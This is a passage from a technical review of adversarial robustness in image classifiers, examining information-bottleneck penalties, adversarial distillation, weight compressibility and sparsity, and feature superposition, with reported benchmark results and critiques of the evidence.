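One way to repair the bottleneck is to penalise sensitivity directly, as Pensia, Jog and Loh do by adding a separate term Φ, the averaged Fisher information about the input. For an encoder f(x) with added noise of variance 1, the conditional bottleneck's penalty is ½‖f(x) − μ_y‖², which depends on where f maps an image. Φ is the average sum of the squared gains of f, which depends on how far the output moves when the input changes. A network can therefore make the conditional penalty small while Φ stays large. But Φ can be small even when f has a steep step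 between data points, and it doesn't show which direction is sensitive.

The Hilbert–Schmidt bottleneck of Wang and colleagues (2021) replaces mutual information with a different measure of dependence. It penalises dependence between Z and X and rewards dependence between Z and Y. In its simplest, linear form, the measure is the sum of squared covariances between every input coordinate and every activation. This sum stays finite for a deterministic network, so the method needs no noise. For a linear layer with independent inputs of variance 1, the sum equals the sum of squared gains. The gains (1, 1) and (1.4, 0.2) from the earlier example both give 2, so the linear form limits average sensitivity but doesn't discourage a network from concentrating its response in one direction. Nonlinear versions detect more kinds of dependence.

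Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, keep mutual information but estimate it without adding noise to Z. Despite the name, the method does not train on attacked inputs. It uses the identity

I(X;Z) = max over T of E[T(x, z)] − log E[e^T(x′, z)],

where x and z belong together in the first average and x′ is an unrelated input in the second. A second network plays the part of T and learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The encoder learns to make this difficult while still predicting the label. To save computation, the algorithm uses only the pixels to which Z responds most strongly.

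The encoder is deterministic, so for continuous inputs the true I(X;Z) is typically infinite and cannot fall. Training instead reduces the dependence that the second network detects, which is a lower bound on the mutual information. The encoder can reduce this bound without discarding information, by encoding it in a form the second network does not detect. The choice of pixels may matter more for robustness, because it directs the penalty at the inputs with the largest gradients, which makes the method resemble a penalty on sensitivity.

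Zhai and Zhang tested their networks with three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, a version of it aimed at a chosen wrong label, and DeepFool, which searches for a small perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. On MNIST, under the fast gradient sign method with an l-infinity budget of 0.1, their network's accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for an ordinary network, 16 per cent for the variational bottleneck and 36 per cent for dropout. On CIFAR-10, the average DeepFool perturbation was 1.40 for their network, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary network and 1.02 for dropout.

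The paper describes its method as the best across all data sets and attacks, but its results include exceptions. Dropout, which has no information penalty, did better in two of the 18 gradient-sign comparisons. In one of these, on CIFAR-10, dropout scored 46.5 per cent and the paper's method scored 41.8 per cent. More importantly, the paper used the kinds of attack that had made earlier bottleneck networks look more robust than they were. The size of the real gain is unknown without a test that uses a multi-step attack with many restarts.

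Zhai and Zhang also claim that robustness is highest at the knee of the trade-off curve, which plots I(Z;Y) against I(X;Z) as the weight on compression varies. When they increased this weight on MNIST, clean accuracy stayed nearly constant and accuracy under fast gradient sign method attacks rose until the network began to lose information about the label. Both accuracies then fell.

The fall beyond the knee is unsurprising, since a network that cannot recognise clean digits will not recognise perturbed ones either. The rise before the knee is more interesting, but the evidence for it comes from a single-step attack. The knee is also a less precise guide than it sounds, because Kolchinsky and colleagues' result means that, when the input fully determines the label, every compression weight between 0 and 1 leads in theory to the same corner of the curve.

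### Conditional compression in spiking networks

Some researchers still apply the penalty without adversarial training. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does so in networks whose neurons send discrete pulses over several time steps. Its penalty is close to Fischer and Alemi's, except that the variances of each class's reference distribution are learned as well as the means.

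The strongest evidence for a benefit comes from tests with random noise, which compared an ordinary spiking network with the penalised one on three image data sets, using three kinds of noise at two strengths each. The penalised network was more accurate in all 18 cases, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. It also beat four other bottleneck methods in 15 of the 18. With 30 per cent of pixels set to black or white, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.6 per cent for the ordinary network, 86.6 per cent with a standard bottleneck penalty and 87.1 per cent with the conditional one. So the penalty itself helps a little against noise, and most of that help doesn't depend on the class-specific references.

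Zha and colleagues also report higher accuracy under adversarial attack. They used the fast gradient sign method and two multi-step attacks of seven steps each, with l-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They did not use adversarial training, so any real gain over the ordinary network would come from the bottleneck.

Such a gain is unusually hard to confirm in spiking networks. A neuron either fires or does not, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker has to use a smooth substitute for the firing function, and a poor substitute sends the attack in the wrong direction. The encoder's noise during training may also add saturation. Seven steps along approximate gradients are therefore a weak test, and Korshunova and colleagues' results show how much a stronger attack can change the outcome.

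### Bottlenecks combined with adversarial training

Other recent work combines a bottleneck with adversarial training and tests the resulting networks with AutoAttack. The robust accuracies are much higher and more reliable, but it is harder to tell what the bottleneck contributes.

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2023 method by Kuang and colleagues. In distillation, a smaller student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. Here the teacher is already adversarially trained, and the student learns from clean and attacked images. The loss also penalises the squared distance between the student's and teacher's internal activations on attacked images, and learned weights determine which student layer should match which teacher layer.

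The method treats this distance as the compression term of the bottleneck, but the distance is not an estimate of I(X;Z). A student that copies its teacher's activations keeps whatever information about the input the teacher keeps, which could be a lot. Takahashi and colleagues add a second teacher, trained only on clean images, to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. In their joint version, the student matches the activations of both teachers.

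The table shows their comparison, with accuracies in per cent. For their own models, they trained against l-infinity perturbations of 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.4 | 47.8 | 56.2 | 25.5 |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 83.5 | 49.8 | 57.4 | 24.9 |
| Hilbert–Schmidt bottleneck | 85.1 | 49.8 | 59.1 | 25.3 |
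| RSLAD, robust distillation without a bottleneck | 83.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 28.4 |
| Bottleneck distillation, one teacher | 83.6 | 51.8 | 58.3 | 29.0 |
| Bottleneck distillation, two teachers (joint) | 84.0 | 51.9 | 59.5 | 28.8 |

The Hilbert–Schmidt bottleneck scores close to adversarial training under AutoAttack, which suggests that this version also used attacked images in training. Its robust accuracy is two points higher than that of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and a fraction of a point lower on CIFAR-100, and its clean accuracy is higher on both.

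Most of the robustness in the distillation results comes from sources other than the bottleneck term. Takahashi and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies adversarial training as the source of robustness and distillation as a way of passing it on. RSLAD is the fairest comparison because it distils from a robust teacher without the bottleneck term. The one-teacher bottleneck method beats it by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100, margins small enough that differences in teachers, tuning or random seeds could explain them.

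Takahashi and colleagues also removed the learned layer weights. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.8 to 51.9 per cent in the one-teacher method and fell from 51.9 to 51.4 per cent in the joint method. This experiment tests how the student's layers are paired with the teacher's, but not whether matching them matters. To isolate the effect of the term that the method calls compression, one would have to set that term's weight to zero, keep the same teachers and adversarial training, and repeat the comparison over several seeds.

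## Low-rank and sparse structure in weights and activations

Engineers compress neural networks to save memory and computing time, for example by deleting neurons or replacing a weight matrix with one of lower rank. This works best when a few neurons or singular values dominate the weights. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Barsbey and colleagues argue that such dominance also makes a network easier to attack. They found the effect in many kinds of network, but they varied the structure of the weights and did not measure I(X;Z). Other researchers have found that sparse networks can be more robust than dense ones. Much of the disagreement depends on whether compression only removes directions or also amplifies those that remain.

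### Concentrating a fixed amount of weight

The Frobenius norm of a weight matrix, ‖W‖_F, measures its overall size. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or equivalently of the squared singular values. A matrix with 100 singular values and a norm of 1 could have all of them equal to 0.1, or four equal to 0.5 and the rest zero. The largest gain is five times as large in the second case, but the average response to random noise is the same. In both cases, a random step of length one across 100 inputs moves the output by 0.1 (root mean square). In the Gaussian layer described earlier, concentrating the norm in four directions would also lower I(X;Z).

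The definition of compressibility that Barsbey and colleagues use, outlined earlier, has a precise form. If θ_k keeps the k largest entries of a list θ and sets the rest to zero, then θ is (q, k, ε)-compressible when

‖θ − θ_k‖_q ≤ ε‖θ‖_q,

where the q-norm is the sum of absolute values for q = 1 and ordinary length for q = 2. They also define a spread, β, by setting the k-th largest entry equal to (1 − β) times the largest. The lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both lose 2 out of 14 when one keeps the top two entries, but their spreads are 0.8 and 0. Spread matters for the largest gain. Four non-zero singular values with a Frobenius norm of about 1 could be 0.5 each, or they could be 0.9 and three of 0.25.

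A weight matrix W is spectrally compressible if a few of its singular values dominate the rest, which makes a low-rank approximation accurate. Neuron compressibility instead compares neurons by the sum of the absolute values of their incoming weights. If a few neurons dominate, deleting the others has little effect.

An operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input, links each form of structure to one attack norm. In the l2 norm, this factor is the largest singular value. In the l-infinity norm, it is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron, because an attacker who can shift every input by δ can match the sign of each shift to the sign of its weight.

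### Bounds for one layer and for a whole network

For an h × h matrix with spectral compressibility (q = 1), Barsbey and colleagues prove that

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F.

The upper bound on the largest gain rises as fewer singular values dominate and as their spread grows. With h = 100 and a Frobenius norm of 1, the bound equals the true value of 0.1 when there are a hundred equal singular values. With four equal ones, the bound is 2.5, but the true value is 0.5, and the Frobenius norm already limits every singular value to 1. An increase in the bound also doesn't prove that the largest gain increases.

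A lower bound in the paper's appendix makes the case better:

‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − hε²)/k) · ‖W‖_F.

For four equal singular values it gives 0.5, the true value. If the other 96 singular values hold 5 per cent of the total, it still gives 0.43. Strong spectral compressibility therefore forces the largest gain up if the Frobenius norm is fixed.

The bound for neuron compressibility also depends on how many weights each neuron uses. The table shows three 100 × 100 matrices, each with a Frobenius norm of 1 and non-zero weights of equal size.

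| Non-zero weights | Size of each | Largest l-infinity gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 400, filling four rows | 0.05 | 5 |
| 400, four in every row | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Keeping four whole neurons raises the l-infinity gain fivefold, while keeping the same number of weights scattered across all the neurons cuts it to a fifth. This matches the experiments, in which a penalty on individual weights offset the harm from neuron compressibility under l-infinity attacks but not the harm from spectral compressibility under l2 attacks.

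Barsbey and colleagues then bound the Lipschitz constant of all the layers before the final classifier. This constant is the largest possible ratio of the distance between two representations to the distance between their inputs. Multiplying the layers' operator norms gives a valid but pessimistic upper bound, because the strongest output direction of each layer may not line up with the strongest input direction of the next. Suppose two layers each have a gain of 5 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Their combined gain is 25 if the strong directions line up, but only 0.5 if the strong output direction of the first layer lines up with the weak input direction of the second.

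Alignment terms correct for this by measuring how strongly the dominant directions of two neighbouring layers combine, relative to the worst case, and lowering the bound when they combine weakly. An exact calculation would have to cover every pattern of active and inactive ReLU units, so the paper uses an approximate search.

For a two-class problem with logistic loss, the loss under attack therefore exceeds the clean loss by at most the budget times the Lipschitz bound times the norm of the final layer's weights. Barsbey and colleagues tested this on MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 300 units and varied the rank of the weight matrices. The bound correlated with the measured gap between the two losses at 0.947 but was about ten times too large. It therefore ranks these networks well but doesn't give a useful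 guarantee for any of them. The layer norms rose with compressibility while the alignment terms showed no consistent pattern, so the norms probably account for most of the correlation.

### Attacks on compressible networks

To separate the concentration of singular values from their overall size, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST and penalised that layer's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. After every step they rescaled the layer to keep its Frobenius norm fixed. The penalty then favours concentration. For example, a hundred singular values of 0.1 and four of 0.5 both give a Frobenius norm of 1, but the first set adds up to 10 and the second to 2. Networks trained with a stronger penalty tolerated the deletion of more singular values, but their accuracy under attack fell sharply.

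As the penalty rose, the attack moved the representation further relative to the length of the clean representation, so the layer was not simply amplifying the image and the perturbation equally. The perturbations also lay more along the leading singular directions. The researchers trained two further networks on CIFAR-10, one with the penalty and one without, and compared 100 perturbations with the first 20 singular directions. Perturbations against the unpenalised network used all 20, while those against the penalised network concentrated on a few.

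For one image, projected gradient descent settled on the leading sensitive direction by its sixth step. Attackers can also find these directions without access to the weights. An attack called NES, which uses only the network's output scores, reached them after about 200 steps. It averages random perturbations, weighting each by its effect on the loss. Those that happen to point slightly towards a sensitive direction have the largest effect, so they dominate the average.

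The decline in robustness also appeared in larger networks, including ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. It appeared with low-rank weight matrices and with group lasso, a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. For ResNet18, it held under five attacks, including AutoAttack and Square Attack. Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients, so gradient obfuscation in the less compressible networks is unlikely to explain the decline.

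Vision transformers showed the same pattern, and so did CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on captioned photographs with a sparsity penalty, then used it to classify ImageNet photographs without further training. Models trained with a stronger penalty were less robust.

Most of these results appear only as graphs, but the paper gives numbers for two pretrained transformers fine-tuned with a neuron-sparsity penalty of strength α. One is a standard vision transformer (ViT). The other, Swin, restricts most of its comparisons between patches to small windows of the image. Its data set, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

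| Penalty α | ViT, CIFAR-10, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, SVHN, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The Swin results are more convincing than the ViT results because Swin's robust accuracy fell by 30 points while its clean accuracy fell by only 1.4. The ViT also became worse at classifying clean images. In both models, the mildest penalties reduced robustness only slightly, while stronger ones reduced it sharply.

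For models without full adversarial training, the researchers cut the l-infinity budget from the usual 8/255 to 2/255, because at 8/255 such models misclassify almost every image regardless of their structure. They say the pattern holds at other budgets, but the figures they give for this vary the share of attacked images in training, not compressibility.

Adversarial training doesn't remove the effect either. When attacked images made up half of each batch, with a full budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was higher overall but still fell as compressibility rose. The weakness also carries over to new tasks. When the researchers trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, froze it and fitted only a new final layer for CIFAR-10, the models with more compressible weights were again less robust.

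### Universal perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that causes errors on many images, whereas an ordinary one targets a single image. The theory predicts that compressibility helps an attacker find such a perturbation, because the sensitive directions come from the weights and so are the same for all inputs. Larger weights overall should not have this effect, since they don't favor any direction.

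Barsbey and colleagues tested this in fully connected networks and in ResNet18. Raising the sparsity penalty at a fixed Frobenius norm made networks more vulnerable to both ordinary and universal perturbations. Training with a larger fixed Frobenius norm and no penalty made them more vulnerable only to ordinary ones. Conversely, training ResNet18 on universal perturbations left much less spread among the dominant neurons than training on ordinary ones did.

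The result for universal perturbations supports the proposed mechanism, but the result for larger weights needs a different explanation. In a ReLU network without bias terms, such as these fully connected ones, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant after training doesn't change any prediction, so the loss of robustness must come from how the larger norm changes training. The Lipschitz bound grows with the norm in either case, so it can't be used to distinguish a harmless rescaling from a harmful change.

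### Pruning and possible remedies

Most of these experiments attacked compressible networks that had not yet been compressed. To test the effect of pruning itself, the researchers compared two adversarially trained ResNet18 models, one ordinary and one trained with a sparsity penalty. No pruned version of the penalised model was as accurate as the unpruned ordinary model, on clean or attacked images. But as the researchers deleted more filters (the convolutional equivalent of neurons), the ordinary model's accuracy collapsed, while the penalised model lost much less. Training a network to be compressible can therefore be the more robust choice if the network has to be small. With fine-tuning after pruning, robust accuracy deteriorated much faster than clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning used attacked images.

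Barsbey and colleagues propose several remedies based on their bounds:

- Allow every layer the same relative loss ε and delete as many filters as that permits, instead of deleting the same share from each layer.
- During training, penalise the variance in size among the largest 5 per cent of filters in each layer, which lowers the spread without making the network less compressible.
- Penalise alignment between the dominant directions of neighbouring layers.

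The first two together improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning, and the third improved robustness in a separate experiment. The researchers also found that two existing robust pruning methods kept operator norms lower than ordinary pruning did, though neither was designed to do so. One of these methods uses no adversarial training. The researchers still doubt that any remedy can completely remove the danger, and they suggest combining moderate pruning with other kinds of compression, such as storing weights at lower precision.

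The method of inducing compressibility also matters. Ordinary group lasso both shrinks and concentrates the weights. At low strengths it slightly improved the robustness of ResNet18, and the harm from concentration outweighed the benefit only at higher strengths. Most of the main experiments control for scale by fixing the Frobenius norm or using a scale-invariant version of group lasso. This is the right way to isolate the mechanism, but in practice compression may change both the scale and the concentration of the weights.

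### When sparse weights help

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, studied removing individual weights instead of whole neurons. They repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained the network. In small networks on MNIST and deeper ones on CIFAR-10, robustness to both l-infinity and l2 attacks rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell, sometimes before clean accuracy did.

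They also tested two very sparse networks from an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, along with the dense originals. The l-infinity column gives the percentage accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, and the l2 column gives the average size of the change needed to cause an error.

| Network | Weights removed | l-infinity attack | l2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | None | 26.6 | 1.39 |
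| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2 | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | None | 78.9 | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9 | 1.74 |

The sparse version of LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network, was more robust than the dense one in one of the l2 and l-infinity norms and less robust in the other. Guo and colleagues find a similar split in their analysis of linear classifiers. The smallest l-infinity change that causes an error is the classifier's score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. If the length of the weight vector stays fixed, sparsity lowers that sum and so raises the change required. The smallest l2 change is the score divided by the length, so sparsity brings no direct benefit.

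Guo and colleagues' theorem for deep networks offers less support than it seems to. It bounds the expected Lipschitz constant by a fixed number times 1 − η, where η increases with sparsity. But in the proof, η comes from the chance that random deletion leaves every unit in the last hidden layer inactive. If 100 units were each inactive half the time, independently, that chance would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the bound would barely shrink. The experiments are better evidence, though both l-infinity attacks take only one gradient step. Guo and colleagues also mention two studies from the same period that reached opposite conclusions about pruning.

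A threshold also appears in later theoretical work. In *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, Feng and colleagues (2025) find that sparsity lowers an upper bound on local sensitivity but sharply raises the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. They recommend constraining the condition number when sparsity is high. Their argument links high sparsity to a small weight norm and holds the ratio of output error to input error constant. But a small norm can't raise the condition number on its own, because multiplying a matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change the ratio of its singular values.

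Other results in favour of sparsity concern whether robustness on the training images carries over to new ones. Balda, Behboodi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression*, prove that it carries over better when the weights are approximately sparse. They count weights by dividing (Σ√|wᵢ|)² by Σ|wᵢ|, so one weight of 1 and four of 0.01 count as 1.9 weights instead of 5. In a small MNIST experiment, adversarial training lowered this count. Correlations between sparsity and robustness therefore need caution, since here the robust training produced the sparsity.

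*Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that sparsity during adversarial training narrows the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images while keeping robust accuracy competitive. Both results are compatible with a larger gain in a few directions, because a bound on the train-test gap does not determine how robust the network is on the training images.

### Low-rank training with controlled singular values

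If unequal gains cause the harm, rather than low rank itself, a low-rank network with nearly equal gains should avoid it. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*. They found that the condition numbers of low-rank layers grew enormously during ordinary training, and argue that the singular values grow to make up for the missing parameters.

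The condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest gain to its smallest, measures relative sensitivity. With gains of 3 and 0.1, it is 30. An input of length 1 along the weak direction then produces an output of length 0.1, and a step of 0.01 along the strong direction moves this output by 0.03. A 1 per cent change in the input therefore changes the output by 30 per cent. For low-rank matrices, the ratio uses the smallest nonzero gain.

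The method stores each weight matrix as USVᵀ, where S is small and has the same non-zero singular values as the whole matrix. After each update, any singular value of S outside a narrow band is moved to the nearest edge of the band. The band is centred on the root mean square of the singular values, and its width limits the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, to 1 + τ. For singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2 and τ = 0.1, the root mean square is 1.83 and the band runs from 1.74 to 1.92. The singular values become 1.92, 1.74 and 1.74, and the condition number falls from 15 to 1.1.

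The table gives accuracy in per cent for VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The attack is the fast gradient sign method with an l-infinity budget of 0.006, or about 1.5/255.

| Training method | Parameters removed | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 90.9 | 46.4 |
| Full rank, all singular values equal | 0% | 89.7 | 45.1 |
| Low rank, no control | 50% | 90.0 | 38.6 |
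| Low rank, τ = 0 | 50% | 91.3 | 41.6 |
| Low rank, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 91.2 | 52.1 |
| Low rank, no control | 80% | 88.1 | 32.3 |
| Low rank, τ = 0 | 80% | 90.5 | 42.4 |
| Low rank, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 90.6 | 37.6 |

Controlling the singular values improved robustness at both levels of compression. With half the parameters removed and τ = 0.1, the network was more robust than the ordinary one, which is good evidence that low rank need not make a network fragile. But the condition number can't fully explain these results. If it did, τ = 0 would be the best setting throughout, but it did worse than τ = 0.1 at 50 per cent compression. The full-rank network with equal singular values was also slightly less robust than the ordinary one. Savostianova and colleagues used only a single-step attack, so a multi-step attack might reduce or change these differences.

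### Removing a direction or amplifying the rest

Perturbations along a deleted direction cannot affect the output, but amplifying the remaining directions lets an attacker change the output more with a perturbation of the same size. Compression methods often do both, so whether they improve robustness depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose two classes are centred at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, and 100 other coordinates are zero at both centres and carry no evidence about the class. A classifier adds x₁ to a weighted sum of the other coordinates and predicts the class from the sign of the result. The table gives the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction at a class centre.

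| Weights on the irrelevant coordinates | l2 size | l-infinity size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on all 100 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 on four, zero on the rest | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 on four, zero on the rest | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 1 on four, zero on the rest | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Removing 96 irrelevant coordinates makes the classifier more robust in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. Raising the other four weights from 0.1 to 0.5 restores the original sum of squared weights, which cancels the entire l2 gain. Raising them to 1 makes the classifier easier to fool in l2 than it was before the removal, though still harder to fool in l-infinity. If the deleted coordinates had carried evidence about the class, removing them could have done harm even without raising the other weights.

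Limiting activations has produced similarly mixed results. Guo and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with a penalty on the size of the activations, which leaves more of them at zero. The table uses the same two measures of robustness as before.

| Network | Zero activations | Clean | l-infinity attack | l2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45% | 98.2 | 28.6 | 1.32 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 76% | 98.3 | 39.9 | 1.59 |
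| LeNet-300-100 | 95% | 98.0 | 21.0 | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51% | 99.1 | 73.9 | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 97.5% | 99.2 | 77.3 | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 99.1 | 67.4 | 2.08 |

Both networks were most robust at the middle level of sparsity. Clean accuracy barely changed, so measuring it would not have shown that the sparsest versions had become more fragile.

Two other groups limited the number of dimensions that activations occupy and reported a benefit. Sanyal and colleagues, in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, added a penalty that pushes a layer's activations towards a low-dimensional subspace. They found greater robustness to random and adversarial perturbations without adversarial training.

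Nassar and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, made the variance of the activations along the n-th strongest direction proportional to 1/n, so weaker directions have less variance but stay in use. Neuroscientists had observed a similar pattern in the mouse visual cortex. Networks with this pattern were more robust to adversarial attacks. With 100 directions, the strongest holds 19 per cent of the variance, and the effective number of dimensions, calculated with the same formula as local dimensionality, is about 16.

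These results don't contradict those of Barsbey and colleagues, because the spectrum of the activations depends on how much the data vary as well as on the layer's gains. A layer with low-rank weights doesn't respond to some input directions, whatever the input, whereas activations can look low-dimensional just because the data hardly vary in some direction. If an input coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a gain of 5, the activation has a standard deviation of 0.05 and would count as minor in a measure based on variance. But an attacker who shifts that coordinate by 0.1 moves the activation by 0.5, ten times its standard deviation.

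## Representations that hold more features than dimensions

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. Some have proposed it as a cause of adversarial vulnerability, because changing one feature also changes the signal that later layers receive about others. Compression here means a limit on the number of dimensions, and studies of superposition generally don't measure I(X;Z).

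### Sparse features in too few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Each of the n features is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network encodes the list x as m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n, and decodes it with the same weights:

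x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column wᵢ of W is the direction that stores feature i. When the features are usually active, the network stores the m most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. When they are sparse, meaning usually zero, it stores more than m. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features when they were dense, four in opposite pairs at 80 per cent sparsity, and all five in a pentagon at 90 per cent.

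Three features in two dimensions show the cost. Give them directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, so that each pair has an inner product of −0.5. Before the ReLU, and with no bias, the readout of each feature is its own value minus half the sum of the other two:

- The input (1, 0, 0) gives readouts of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect.
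- The input (1, 1, 0) gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network reconstructs both active features at half their value.

This effect of one feature on another's readout is called interference. If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, 99 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have only one, so interference rarely causes errors.

A representation can have fewer dimensions than features without losing information. If at most two of the three features are active, the two numbers in h determine all three values exactly, although this simple decoder fails to recover them.

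### How small changes add up

An attacker isn't limited to the combinations of features that occur in the data. If the attacker changes each feature j by dⱼ, the readout of feature i changes by

Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) dⱼ.

Suppose feature i overlaps with 100 others, each with an inner product of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing one of the others by 0.01 moves the readout of feature i by only 0.001. But an attacker who changes all 100 by 0.01, matching the sign of each change to the sign of the overlap, moves the readout by 0.1. Changing feature i itself by 0.01 as well brings the total to 0.11, which is 11 times the effect possible without overlap under an l-infinity limit of 0.01.

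The gain is smaller when the perturbation's l2 norm is limited. The best perturbation is then proportional to the overlaps, and it multiplies the effect by the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps, including feature i's overlap of 1 with itself. In the example, this factor is √(1 + 100 × 0.01) ≈ 1.41. If n unit vectors are spread evenly over m dimensions, the factor is √(n/m).

Superposition also concentrates the gains of the whole network in fewer directions. If we ignore the ReLU, a network with a separate dimension for each of three features has gains of 1, 1 and 1 from input to output. Storing the features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to each other, changes the gains to 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The sum is the same, but the largest gain is 50 per cent higher.

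Training does little to prevent this, because the loss averages over inputs in which few features are active together. A small negative bias removes the weak interference that such inputs cause, but coordinated changes to the input can cause more interference than the bias removes. Elhage and colleagues point out that more data would not help, because superposition is the best solution for sparse data even when the data are unlimited.

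### Vulnerability in the toy model

To test the idea, Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with l2 perturbations of up to 10 per cent of the average input length. Gradient attacks failed on very sparse inputs because most ReLU units were off and passed back no gradient. The researchers therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from W and used the most damaging one.

Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, ‖W‖_F²/m. Each stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so ‖W‖_F² is roughly the number of stored features. Some of this agreement follows from the algebra, since for evenly spread features the square of the attacker's l2 factor equals the number of features per dimension, n/m.

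Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was active from always to 10 per cent of the time. With the calculated attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. With a one-step gradient attack, vulnerability also rose overall with features per dimension but dipped where the network stored features in opposite pairs, so vulnerability cannot depend only on the number of features per dimension.

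In both studies the researchers changed the sparsity of the data, which changed superposition but might also affect vulnerability in other ways. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparsity should make networks look more robust, because fewer ReLU units are active, and that their results therefore understate the effect of superposition.

### Classes that share dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied classification instead of reconstruction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, the input contains evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and then computes a score for each class. Because the rule for the correct label is known, the researchers can check whether a perturbation caused the network to misclassify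 the input or changed the correct label.

For example, let four classes have one input feature each, and store them in two dimensions along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The score of class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and the score of class 2 is x₂ − x₄. The input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0) belongs to class 1, which wins by 0.6 to 0.5. An attacker changes the input to (0.56, 0.54, 0.04, 0). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but class 2 now wins by 0.54 to 0.52, because x₃ lowers the score of class 1 even though it is evidence for neither class. If x₃ had stayed at 0, class 1 would have won by 0.56 to 0.54.

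Overlap does not always create this weakness. With three class directions 120 degrees apart, each class's score equals 1.5 times its evidence minus half the total evidence. The subtracted term is the same for every class, so the class with the most evidence always scores highest, and no adversarial example exists. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but this case shows that the claim depends on how the directions are arranged.

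The table shows their main measurement, the percentage of inputs that the network classifies correctly under an l2 attack of size 0.2.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, since the leading class tends to have a smaller margin. But this can't explain the whole decline, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions has a robust accuracy of 87.2 per cent, while one with eight classes in two dimensions has 11.1 per cent. In another test, the researchers forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. These experiments changed the overlap much more directly than the earlier ones, and are good evidence of cause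 and effect in this small network.

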